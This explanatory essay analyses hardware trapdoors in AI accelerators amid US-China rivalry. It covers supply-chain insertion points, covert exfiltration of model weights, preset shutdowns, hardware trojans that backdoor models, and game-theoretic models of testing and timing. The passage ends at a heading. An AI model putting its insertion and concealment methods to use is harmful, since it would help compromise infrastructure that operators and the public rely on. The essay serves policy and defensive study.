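# Hardware trapdoors in AI chips and the rivalry between the United States and China

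## What a hardware trapdoor is and who could install one

A hardware trapdoor is hidden access or control that someone deliberately built into a chip, circuit board or larger device. Anyone who knows about it can bypass the machine's normal security, or change what the machine does, without the owner finding out. The more common terms in the literature are "backdoor" and "trojan", which Sahu (2024) treats as the same thing in *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors*.

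Governments have worried about such access for decades. The worry now extends to AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, because a handful of companies design them and the parts come from countries that do not trust one another. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI accelerators, to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. By August 2026 American officials were drafting a ban on new Chinese optical parts for data centres. They feared data theft, malware and disruption, according to sources who spoke to Reuters (*Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*, Gulf Times, 2026).

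### Trapdoors, flaws and declared controls

A trapdoor, unlike an accidental flaw, is put there on purpose. Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018, let programs on Intel, AMD and Arm processors read memory they should not have been able to access. Engineers had designed the processors to save time by guessing a program's next steps and running them early, but had overlooked the traces this would leave behind. An attacker can exploit such a flaw as thoroughly as a trapdoor. The chip itself does not show whether a flaw was intended. A designer can make a trapdoor look like a mistake, which Sahu gives as one reason why confirmed cases are so rare. Evidence of intent therefore usually has to come from outside the chip, from a document or a witness.

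An undocumented function, meaning a working feature left out of the public documentation, is not necessarily a trapdoor, and some are harmless. Since 2008 nearly all Intel chipsets have contained the Management Engine, a small separate computer that has access to memory and the network and keeps running when the main machine is off. Sahu counts the engine as a backdoor, but Intel denies that it is one. In 2017 researchers at the security company Positive Technologies found a setting, absent from Intel's public manuals, that turns most of the engine off. Intel said that equipment makers had asked for the setting in connection with a US government security programme. Intel had therefore included this unpublished function deliberately, and its effect was to reduce outside access.

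A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's own circuits. It has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does. A designer might add a few gates that skip a security check when a particular sequence of inputs arrives. Until then the chip behaves normally, and testers cannot try every sequence, so testing can miss the trojan. An implant is added after the chip has left the factory, when someone attaches a component or alters the firmware (the low-level software stored in a device). In 2018 Bloomberg alleged an implant of this kind, saying that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server boards from the American company Supermicro. The companies involved denied the story, and no conclusive evidence has appeared.

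A declared control is one that the seller tells the buyer about. An example is the offline licence, one of the designs in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. The chip uses up its licence as it computes, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

The same circuit can be a backdoor or a declared control, depending largely on what its owner has been told. John Deere can remotely disable a stolen tractor with a kill switch, which Sahu classifies as a backdoor partly because owners may not know of it or have agreed to it. For a farmer who read about the switch before buying, it is a declared control. The Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency designed in the 1990s, is similarly hard to classify. CNAS describes its provision for government access as a built-in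 back door, but the US government announced that access along with the chip. A declared control can also make an undeclared one easier to hide, because a chip with a published remote shutdown already contains the payload, and whoever installs the trapdoor only has to conceal a second key.

### The production chain and who controls each step

Companies that design AI accelerators buy ready-made design blocks for standard jobs such as memory control, many of them from Arm in Britain or from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States. Engineers put the chip together with electronic design software, and Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA hold about 70 per cent of the market for it, according to Sahu. A state with power over a block vendor could have malicious logic placed in a block, and every customer who used the block would then copy that logic into their own chip. A tampered-with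 design tool could add extra logic gates while it translates an engineer's description into circuitry. Either method would appeal to a state because it reaches many products at once, but those could include products made by its allies and its own companies, which use the same blocks and tools.

Nvidia and its closest American rival, AMD, are both based in California, and Google designs its own accelerators with help from Broadcom. A chip's designer has more options for installing a trapdoor than anyone else in the supply chain. Sahu judges that a skilled attacker with the design files could insert one relatively easily. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, which leaves plenty of room to hide one. The company could also build the trapdoor knowingly, by choice or because its government compelled it. For Nvidia, that is the US government, which makes the United States the most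 important supplier state (a state with power over a stage of production) for most of the world's AI computing.

Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends a finished layout file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC makes the silicon for Nvidia's leading accelerators in Taiwan and, since 2025, has made some of it in Arizona. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a dishonest foundry, a rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the file in transit could tamper with a design after it is sent. Any of them could insert or replace logic cells, or change only the electrical properties of a few transistors.

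An attacker at this step can sabotage a chip without adding hidden logic that obeys commands. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes an untrusted foundry or block vendor that tampers with the arithmetic units so that they wear out early and make errors, but only after the chip has passed the designer's tests. Sahu rates tampering at the foundry as harder than tampering with the design, because the attacker needs physical access to the manufacturing process and a deep understanding of the layout. Taiwan's government has little reason to sabotage chips made for the island's best customers. Beijing has no authority over TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so it would have to recruit an insider.

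The processor sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, constantly pass through this memory. Each stack rests on a logic chip that controls the flow of data, and whoever controls that chip's design could in principle copy or change bits there. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory on a shared base called an interposer, mostly in Taiwan. At this step, a state could have a genuine chip swapped for a doctored one, or have the interposer altered to add a connection between chips that was not in the original design.

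Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble most AI servers, in plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. A state with power over an assembly plant could add components to a server's circuit board or alter the management controller, a small computer on the board that lets administrators restart or reprogram the server remotely. Chinese companies also supply parts to the American supply chain at this stage. Victory Giant, a Guangdong company, has made circuit boards for Nvidia's AI servers, but the American supply chain depends more on Chinese optical transceivers.

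A transceiver is a small module at either end of a fibre link that turns electrical signals into light and back (Stanciuc, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, 2026). Chinese companies supply about two-thirds of the world's transceivers by unit, and Western competitors could not take over the volume of the two largest within one to two years, according to Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026). Those two, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centres (Foundation for American Innovation, *China’s Hidden Point of Leverage*, 2026). Electronics360 reported that in June 2026 the US government put Innolight on its list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, a designation Innolight denies.

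A module like this can be a small computer. One patent on uspto.report describes a transceiver with a processor and memory that accepts new firmware over the fibre, mixed in with ordinary data. Some of the attacks Americans fear from transceivers would be easier to carry out than others. A module that fails on a set date needs little more than a timer. To steal data, a module would have to pick out the valuable part of a stream of hundreds of gigabits per second and then get it out of the building.

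A state can install a trapdoor during shipping by intercepting equipment, altering it and sending it on, which is called interdiction. This requires only control over a port or a courier, so transit countries can do it as well as producers. After delivery, a trapdoor can be installed through a firmware update. Nvidia's accelerators accept only firmware that carries Nvidia's cryptographic signature. This blocks firmware from outsiders, but Nvidia, and potentially Washington through Nvidia, can still change a chip's behaviour years after the sale. Owners have trouble checking the updates they receive because vendors keep their source code secret and some encrypt the files.

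Huawei's Ascend accelerators put Beijing in much the same position. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip arm, designs them, SMIC in Shanghai manufactures processors for them, and Huawei writes the firmware. But when the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Ascend 910-series chips in 2024 and 2025, it found processor silicon from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would switch to memory of its own design during 2026. A foreign state would have little chance of tampering with parts that reach Huawei through intermediaries or out of old stock, since it would have to know in advance where they were going. A government other than these two that wants AI accelerators in quantity is therefore mostly choosing between exposure to Washington and exposure to Beijing.

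### What the access could yield, and when it needs a channel

Attackers have traditionally wanted to get into a network and take data out. Those who target AI may also want to slow a system down, flood its outputs with false alarms or make a model less accurate, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States (Smith and Ingram, 2025). Some of these attacks require no contact with the attacker, which limits the protection that an isolated data centre can give, even though it has no link to the internet and staff carry data in and out by hand. Militaries can work that way, and so can some companies while they train a model, but a company that sells a chatbot to the public cannot isolate the machines that answer the questions.

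| Use of the trapdoor | Does it need an outside channel? | What isolation blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing model weights | Yes, outward and with high capacity | Theft over the network, but not theft by someone on site |
| Observing workloads | Yes, outward, though a very slow one will do | Reports over the network |
| Degrading training | No | Only remote commands to start, stop or adjust |
| Altering outputs | No, if the attacker knew the model in advance; otherwise yes, inward | Later instructions over the network |
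| Shutdown | No for a preset date or count; yes, inward, for a chosen moment | The remote command, but not the timer |

A model's weights are valuable, but their size makes them slow to steal through a covert channel. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Sending that much data would take about 93 days at one megabit per second and about 250 years at one kilobit per second. A cap on outgoing traffic is therefore worth having even where isolation is impossible. It does much less to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key takes a quarter of a second to send at the slower rate, and a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights some other way needs nothing else. Reports on the workload are also small, and a rival who learned the number of chips in use and the length of the run could estimate how much computing went into a new model.

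An attacker with physical access to a machine can steal a model without using a network. Smith and Ingram cite an attack that extracts entire models from the unencrypted traffic between a GPU, the most common type of accelerator, and the rest of its computer. A visiting repair technician has the access this attack requires.

A trapdoor can spoil a training run without communicating with the saboteur, because a counter inside the chip can trigger it. Ordinary breakdowns would help conceal the sabotage. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. But without a report from the chip, the saboteur could not tell whether the damage was done or the engineers had replaced the bad chips.

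Altering a model's outputs is harder, because the attacker has to know something about the model. *HAMLOCK* (2025) and *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) both assume that the customer gives a trained model to the company that builds custom hardware for it, so the company can fit the trojan to the model. Nvidia, by contrast, sells the same accelerator to many customers and fixes the circuits before their future models exist. To make one of those models give a chosen wrong answer, a trojan in such a chip would probably need further instructions after the sale, most obviously through a firmware or driver update.

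A shutdown on a preset date would work anywhere, but it would stop every chip with the same circuit, including those of friendly buyers, unless the circuit could tell them apart. Shutting down one country's chips during a crisis requires a command. At an isolated site, the command would have to be hidden in something that staff bring in, such as a batch of training text. But software that the owner controls converts the text into numbers and shuffles it before the accelerator processes it, so a signal planted on a web page may not reach the accelerator intact. A network card or a transceiver handles the files in something closer to their original form.

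Firmware also gets into isolated sites, because an owner who refuses updates leaves every known flaw in the equipment unfixed. Installing them means bringing in code that the vendor has signed and that nobody on site can fully read.

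## When hidden access pays for a supplier state

A supplier state may have several ways to put a trapdoor into an AI chip, but it would gain only if the value of the access outweighed the risk of discovery.

### The break-even rule

On a plain cost-benefit view, a state should install a trapdoor if

B > C + qL

B is the value of the access, and C is the cost of building and hiding the trapdoor. The last term is the chance of exposure, q, multiplied by the resulting loss, L. If B is 20, L is 200 and C is zero, the two sides are equal when the chance of exposure is 10 per cent. Above that, the state should not install the trapdoor.

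That 10 per cent has to cover the chip's whole working life and all its owners. Spread over five years, it allows about 2 per cent a year. If a thousand organisations own the chip, and each independently has one chance in 10,000 of finding the trapdoor, the chance that at least one finds it is about 9.5 per cent. A trapdoor in a mass-market chip therefore has to be far better hidden than one in a shipment that a state intercepts on its way to a single customer.

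People can also expose a trapdoor by talking. If twenty engineers and officials know about it, and each has one chance in 200 of revealing it, there is a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Combined with the previous risk, the chance of exposure is about 18 per cent. A state can reduce this risk by telling fewer people, but a trapdoor that the chip's own engineers do not know about has to go unnoticed in their design reviews.

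The rule is reliable only if its inputs are accurate, and B is especially hard to estimate. A government can put a price on lost exports more easily than on a model stolen from a rival or the ability to stop a rival's data centres during a war.

### The state gains and the company pays

An intelligence service or a military benefits from a trapdoor, while most of the commercial loss falls on the company whose name is on the chip. For Nvidia, that loss could be very large. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If exposure of a trapdoor cut its data-centre sales by a tenth for a year, Nvidia would lose about $43 billion in revenue at the current rate.

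A government bears some of the company's loss, for example through lower tax revenue. The US federal government takes 21 per cent of corporate profits. If lost tax were Washington's only concern, a loss of 200 to the company would count as 42 to the state, and the break-even chance of exposure would rise from 10 to 48 per cent. Washington also cares about the country's lead in chips and its allies' trust, so the true break-even chance should be lower. But as long as the state counts less than the whole loss, it will favour some trapdoors that the company would refuse if it had the choice.

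The company therefore has a reason to resist, and it controls the design files. The state could pay the company to cooperate, which raises C. It could also compel the company in secret, but this would involve executives and lawyers who might talk. A third option is to recruit an engineer without management's knowledge.

Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter assumes none from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A Chinese boycott would therefore barely reduce that forecast. The sales at risk are in other countries, where buyers' reactions would depend partly on what else they could buy.

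### How testing changes the odds

The break-even rule treats the chance of exposure as fixed, but a buyer can raise it by testing more. Several researchers have modelled this as a game in which a manufacturer chooses a hardware trojan and a buyer chooses which tests to run. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017), the manufacturer inserts one of four trojans, which do damage worth 1, 2, 4 or 12, and the buyer can test for only two of them. A manufacturer who is caught pays a fine, and whatever one side loses, the other gains.

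With a fine of 8, the manufacturer's best strategy is to choose a trojan at random, but to use the mildest about twice as often as the worst, because the buyer checks for the worst one most often. Saad and colleagues also prove that at some level of fine neither side gains. With their numbers, that fine is about 3.1, a quarter of the worst damage. It is so low because the buyer can check for half of all possible trojans and those checks never miss. The manufacturer in this game has to insert a trojan, so the game can show which one a manufacturer would choose, but not whether it would prefer to sell a chip without a trojan.

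In *Game Theoretic Hardware Trojan Testing under Cost Considerations*, Brahma, Njilla and Nan use a game-theoretic model to calculate how often a buyer must test for each type of trojan before the manufacturer's best choice is to insert none. In one example, a clean chip is worth 80 to the buyer, the fine for a detected trojan is 150, and the two possible trojans do damage of 20 and 40. The buyer must then test for the milder trojan more than 59 per cent of the time and for the worse one more than 63 per cent.

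These figures are too high for a commercial supplier. They come from a zero-sum game, in which the manufacturer loses whenever the buyer gets a working chip and is therefore hard to deter from sabotage. But Nvidia and Washington both benefit when a customer is satisfied. If the manufacturer neither gains nor loses from an honest chip, the thresholds are 12 and 21 per cent with the same numbers, and a supplier that profits from honest sales would be even easier to deter.

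Brahma and colleagues also find that when a buyer's testing budget is too small for full deterrence, a higher fine moves the manufacturer towards more damaging trojans, whose larger gains help offset the penalty. In their example, doubling the fine from 200 to 400 raises the share of the worst of four trojans only slightly, from about 22 to 23 per cent. The higher fine also cuts the testing budget needed for full deterrence by almost half, so the buyer is still better off with it.

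Tests that sometimes fail make a bigger difference. Nan and Brahma's example in *Hardware Trojan Testing with Hierarchical Trojan Types Under Cognitive Biases* happens to use the same gain of 20 and fine of 200 as the break-even example above. In this game, a manufacturer who is caught loses the gain and pays the fine, so the break-even point is 20/220, or about 9 per cent. There are ten possible trojans. Five would bring in 20 each, and the other five would bring in 10 each. The buyer tests for one trojan, and the test catches it half the time if it is there.

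The buyer's best strategy is to test for one of the five worse trojans 72 per cent of the time. When it does, it has a one in five chance of picking the right one and then a one in two chance of catching it, so its overall chance of success is about 7 per cent. The manufacturer nets about 4 on average, even though the fine is ten times the gain. A real chip could hide far more than ten kinds of trojan.

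All the numbers in these games are illustrative, and Saad and colleagues note that no empirical data on such contests exist. For a supplier state, the "fine" for a trapdoor would be lost exports and damaged alliances, since no court can fine it. These losses depend on whether anyone can prove who was responsible. If a trapdoor could pass for an honest mistake, the expected penalty is smaller at every level of testing.

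### Why lasting access is worth saving

A state that has installed a trapdoor still has to decide when to use it, because using it may give it away. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for any hidden way into an opponent's computers. Each year the state sees how much is at stake, s. It knows how likely high and low stakes are in general, but not what next year will bring. The access has two properties:

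- Persistence, P, is the chance that the access will still work next year if the state leaves it unused.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state does use it.

The state picks a threshold, T, and uses the access only in years when the stakes reach it. A discount rate, w, makes next year's gains worth a little less than this year's. The value of the access, V, is then

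V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + Pr(s < T) × wPV

G(T) is the average stakes in the years when the state acts, or E[s | s ≥ T]. The first half of the equation covers those years, when the state collects the stakes and keeps the access with probability S. The second half covers the other years, when it collects nothing and keeps the access with probability P.

The best threshold follows from the equation. Using the access this year brings s + wSV, and holding it back brings wPV. The two are equal when

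s = w(P − S)V

so this is the best value of T. The state should wait longer if the access would last well unused, and act sooner if it can act without losing it.

If the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Pr(s ≥ T) is 1 − T and G(T) is (1 + T)/2. At the best threshold, the equation then simplifies to V = (1 + T²) / (2(1 − wS)), which can be solved together with the rule for T. The table uses w = 0.9.

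| Kind of access | P | S | Best threshold T | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown through a lasting trapdoor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Shutdown through a hole the buyer may soon close | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Quiet spying through a lasting trapdoor | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 1.83 |

A shutdown is obvious to everyone and would probably work only once, so its stealth is low. If the access lasts, the state should let about half the years go by without using it. If the access is likely to disappear, waiting gains little, and the threshold for using it drops by more than half. Quiet spying also has a low threshold, but this is because the state can do it again the next year.

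Assuming that stakes are evenly spread understates the value of waiting, because a major international crisis is rare and matters far more than an ordinary year. Suppose each year has a 5 per cent chance of a crisis with stakes of 100, and the stakes are otherwise 1. With P = 0.9 and S = 0.1, a shutdown capability is worth about 6.5 if the state uses it at the first opportunity and about 22 if the state saves it for a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev use dice to show that the best threshold rises the more rare events outweigh common ones. They warn defenders not to judge their exposure by what they see in quiet times, because an attacker may be holding back.

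Saving the access is still a gamble, because in the crisis example the state has only about one chance in three of still having it when a crisis comes. The buyer cannot patch a trapdoor out of silicon, but it replaces its chips over time. If it retires a fifth of them every year, persistence across the whole fleet cannot be much above 0.8 unless the new chips contain the trapdoor too. A state that wants permanent access therefore has to install the trapdoor again in each generation of chips, which gives others a new chance to find it each time.

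Axelrod and Iliev use a case of open, rather than hidden, supplier power to show how a state can lose by acting too soon. In September 2010 China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports, halted them during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and other countries then paid for production elsewhere so that China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China would have done better to wait for a more important dispute. A chip shutdown would carry a similar risk for the supplier, since customers would pay a good deal to avoid another.

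### Secrecy and deterrence

A state might hope to benefit from a trapdoor without using it, by deterring an opponent who knows that its data centres could stop. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain why this is difficult. An opponent cannot be deterred by a threat it has never heard of. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, for example, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anyone. If the state only claims to have a trapdoor, the opponent may not believe it, and a demonstration gives the opponent a chance to work out a defence.

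Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if the state could duplicate it, and if the opponent might be unable to counter it. A kill switch in silicon would be hard to counter quickly, because the buyer would have to replace its accelerators and might have no other supplier. But it would also be hard to duplicate, because the buyer would distrust every later chip from the same company. A trapdoor that relies on firmware updates is less useful as a threat, because the buyer could refuse updates as soon as it learned of the trapdoor.

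Most of a hidden trapdoor's value has to come from using it. The supplier state may get some deterrence without building one, because a buyer who merely suspects a kill switch may be more cautious in a crisis. But that suspicion may also lead the buyer to order fewer chips.

Keeping a weapon secret can also make it less reliable. In *Article Review 145*, a review of *Conceal or Reveal?*, Holmes (2020) points out that a system may perform badly or fail if nobody has practised using it under realistic conditions. A supplier state could test its trapdoor on chips in its own laboratory, but rehearsing sending the command through the buyer's network and past the buyer's software would risk discovery.

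### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) also addresses how reliable hidden access is likely to be in a crisis. It tries to explain why cyber operations have achieved less than many experts expected. Attackers want an operation to take effect quickly, do a lot of damage and stay under their control. Maschmeyer argues that improving any one of these usually makes the other two worse. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. One who wants to do more damage has to get into more systems, and someone might notice the intrusion in any of them.

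Maschmeyer tests the theory on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine and finds that it holds. But he assumes the attacker has to find weaknesses in a system someone else designed. A supplier state partly avoids this problem because it already knows the chip, and once the trapdoor is in place, a command could take effect in seconds. The slow work comes earlier, while engineers are still designing the chip. The state has to choose the payload then, perhaps years before the crisis in which it will matter.

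The other two limits apply more fully to a supplier state. It can increase the damage by putting the trapdoor into more chips, but then more people can find it. Its control is also incomplete, because it designed the chip but not the data centre. Owners resell chips, move them between sites and rent them out by the hour, so a command meant for a military laboratory could stop the servers of a hospital or of a company from the supplier's own country.

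In a later article, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. That complicates the advice to save access for a crisis, because Axelrod and Iliev's equation has no term for a command that fails, so the access is treated as working equally well in a crisis and at any other time. In the crisis example above, suppose that the shutdown works only one time in ten when it is needed. Waiting is still slightly better than using the access at once, but the access is now worth about 2 instead of 22, which makes the case for installing the trapdoor much weaker.

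### Cheaper ways in

The main objection is that a state rarely needs a hardware trapdoor to get what it wants. It can look for flaws in the software around the chip, recruit someone inside the target organisation, or use the vendor's control over updates. The break-even rule should therefore count only what the trapdoor adds to the access the state could get anyway. If a software flaw already provides 15 of the 20, the trapdoor adds only 5, and with an exposure loss of 200 the break-even chance of exposure falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent.

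The objection is most convincing for spying. A recruited employee at an AI company may be able to copy a model's weights directly, and would know which files were worth copying. The state would also lose much less if the employee were exposed, because discovering one spy does not make customers around the world doubt a whole line of chips. If the state lost only 10 from exposure and gained 15 from the employee's access, it would come out ahead even if exposure was certain to happen eventually.

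Software flaws have similar advantages. Most are honest mistakes, so finding one in use does not show that the vendor or its government put it there. They can also last a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study of the Chrome and Firefox browsers in which others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the known flaws over three years. If a state had kept one of those flaws to itself, the flaw would have had a persistence close to 1, about as good as that of a trapdoor in silicon.

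Signed firmware may be the best substitute for a lasting hardware trapdoor if the state has authority over the vendor. Washington could wait until it had a particular target and then compel Nvidia to sign a malicious update for that customer alone. Until then the chip would contain nothing for anyone to find, which would spare Washington years of exposure risk. It would still get most of the benefit of a lasting trapdoor, and it would not have to guess in advance what it would want the chip to do.

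This method has weaknesses of its own. The company's managers would have to cooperate at the moment of the attack, when they could object or leak. A careful customer could compare its update with the one other customers received. The signature would also be strong evidence against the vendor, whereas a flaw in the circuitry can pass for a mistake. Some targets do not install updates, including owners of smuggled chips who want to avoid contact with the manufacturer.

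The comparison is changing in 2026 because AI models can search code for flaws much faster than people can. Axelrod and Iliev worked out in 2014 that more searching of any kind makes others more likely to rediscover a given flaw, so its persistence falls. Its owner should then use it sooner and for smaller stakes, and its price should drop as more flaws come onto the market. The old browser figures are therefore a poor guide now that the vendor, the buyer and rival intelligence services can all run similar models over the same code.

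This makes a hardware trapdoor even less attractive for everyday spying. A state that can replace a lost flaw within weeks has little reason to protect any one flaw. In the timing model, S rises towards P, so the threshold w(P − S)V falls towards zero and the state uses whatever access it has. But it cannot replace a trapdoor in silicon until the next generation of chips.

AI tools that find software flaws could make a hardware trapdoor either more or less valuable for a shutdown in a crisis. If attackers can count on finding a new flaw within days and getting code onto the target's machines, they don't need a trapdoor. If defenders use the same tools to fix their software faster than attackers can break it, attackers may have no software access when the crisis comes, and a trapdoor that nobody can patch becomes more valuable. A trapdoor is also more useful against an isolated data centre,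 because a timer in the chip is already inside.

AI tools could also make some trapdoors easier to find. A model can search drivers and firmware for commands with no documented purpose, and the chip company can use one to check its design code for logic that no engineer can explain. This makes a trapdoor added at the design stage without the company's knowledge more likely to be found. Such a search is much less likely to find a change made at the foundry, because the change appears only in the finished silicon and not in any code the model can read.

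## How US-China competition changes the calculation

The United States and China each supply parts for the other's computers, so each has to consider trapdoors as both a seller and a buyer. The benefit of a trapdoor to one state also depends on how the other responds, since the other could install its own trapdoors, cut off exports or stop buying.

### How a hub gives a state power

Many economic networks have a few hubs that almost everyone has to use. These hubs form for commercial reasons, because newcomers join the network with the most members and large suppliers have lower costs. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how a state with authority over a hub can use this dependence against others, either by watching what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or by cutting off access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

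The state also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey. Banks in more than 200 countries send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging cooperative based in Belgium. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies could both obtain SWIFT's data and shut others out of the network. In 2012 Washington used its influence to disconnect Iranian banks, as Egan (2025) recounts in *Global Compute and National Security*. Washington could make American internet companies hand over data, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut off another country.

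Unlike a bank, which needs SWIFT for every transfer, a data centre can run an accelerator for years without contacting its manufacturer, so an export ban affects only future deliveries. A trapdoor would extend the supplier state's power to chips that its companies have already sold. It would have a panopticon effect if it reported on workloads and create a chokepoint if it allowed a remote shutdown.

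In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a network position to gain a bargaining advantage. A hidden trapdoor gives no such advantage and cannot deter, because the rival does not know it exists.

### What each side controls

American power is greatest in accelerators. In mid-2025 Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to Egan. TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips for American firms, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print the finest circuits. Washington has no direct authority over TSMC or ASML, so it needs Taiwanese and Dutch help to cut China off completely, but it would not need their help to hide a trapdoor in an American design.

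China's power lies in raw materials, components such as optical transceivers, and older kinds of chip. *Taking on the World's Factory*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, warns of Chinese dominance in chips with features of 28 nanometres or more. These are too coarse for advanced AI but appear in almost everything else, including weapons. The latest American stealth fighter still has systems that use 90-nanometre chips, according to *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman.

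FAS worries most about an embargo, then about defects or vulnerabilities that China might build into the chips. An embargo works only if buyers cannot find another supplier, and several countries make older chips. But a trapdoor doesn't require a dominant market share, because a single Chinese part can stop a machine if the rest of it depends on that part.

### The case for installing trapdoors

When two countries are rivals, the supplier's government can benefit from a customer's loss, which it does not in an ordinary trading relationship. This raises B, the value of access in the break-even rule. Bradford and colleagues write that Washington and Beijing both believe whoever controls technologies such as AI and semiconductors will control geopolitical power. On that view, delaying the other side's AI programme by a year is worth nearly as much as a year's progress at home.

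Trapdoors would put little American revenue in China at risk, since Nvidia's forecasts already assume no data-centre sales there. But smugglers still bring American chips into China despite export controls. A trapdoor would give Washington some power over those chips, and owners who had bought them illegally could not easily complain. Washington could also use trapdoors to learn how much computing power China has.

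Beijing's best argument for sabotage is that China is behind in accelerators, so slowing the United States down could be easier than catching up. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes a similar point about Russia, which may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete. Chinese parts are already inside American data centres. If many of them failed in the first week of a war over Taiwan, the United States could lose computing power just when its military needed it.

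Both states also have past sabotage to consider. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is about backdoors in AI models rather than chips, cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. It concludes that states should be expected to sabotage AI too if it becomes a comparable target.

Each government may also fear that the other has already acted. Suppose a state with a trapdoor gains 20 a year from it and the other state loses 60. Whatever the other state does, each is 20 a year better off with a trapdoor than without. But if both have one, each loses 40 a year, so they face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off with none.

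The two states could still hold back if each expected the other to answer a trapdoor with one of its own. Let d be the yearly chance of discovery, and let next year's gains count for 0.9 of this year's, as in the timing model. Discovery leads to a loss of 40 every year from then on. That is worth 400 when it begins and 360 a year earlier. Cheating pays if

20 > 360d

or if the chance of discovery is below about 5.6 per cent a year. The break-even example in the previous section allowed a chance of only about 2 per cent a year. A trapdoor hidden well enough to pass that test would also be hidden well enough to get around this tacit agreement.

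### The case for restraint

In that game the only punishment is another trapdoor, but a real victim could respond in other ways. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths and critical minerals during a trade dispute, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). China could impose similar controls after discovering an American trapdoor, and the United States could respond to a Chinese one with sanctions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington commit in advance to specific responses to sabotage of American AI, and calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. Such a commitment would deter China only from sabotage it expected the United States to trace.

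Each state also has markets to lose elsewhere. Washington would risk Nvidia's foreign sales outside China. Beijing would risk its companies' sales of components to the United States and its ambition to supply AI infrastructure to developing countries.

Exposure of a trapdoor would also push the victim to make its own chips sooner. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20, and China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips a few weeks later. If talk of ordinary dependence could provoke this reaction, proof of a trapdoor would probably provoke a stronger one. But China was already putting close to $100 billion into chips through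 a state fund, so Washington should count only the extra speed as a drawback of the trapdoor.

A trapdoor can also harm the state that installs it. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientist Joseph Nye, who calls this kind of mutual exposure "entanglement" and argues that it makes states less willing to launch attacks that could damage themselves. The United States would be heavily exposed to a trapdoor in its own accelerators. Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, were due to spend $320 billion in 2025, much of it on AI infrastructure. A trapdoor in Nvidia's standard products would be in their data centres too, and a Chinese spy who learned how it worked could use it against them.

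Washington could avoid most of this harm by altering only a version made for export, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to meet American limits on sales to China. But then Chinese engineers would know which product to examine and could compare it with the versions sold elsewhere. A Chinese transceiver maker that altered only the modules it ships to American customers would face the same problem.

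### What the law can make a company do

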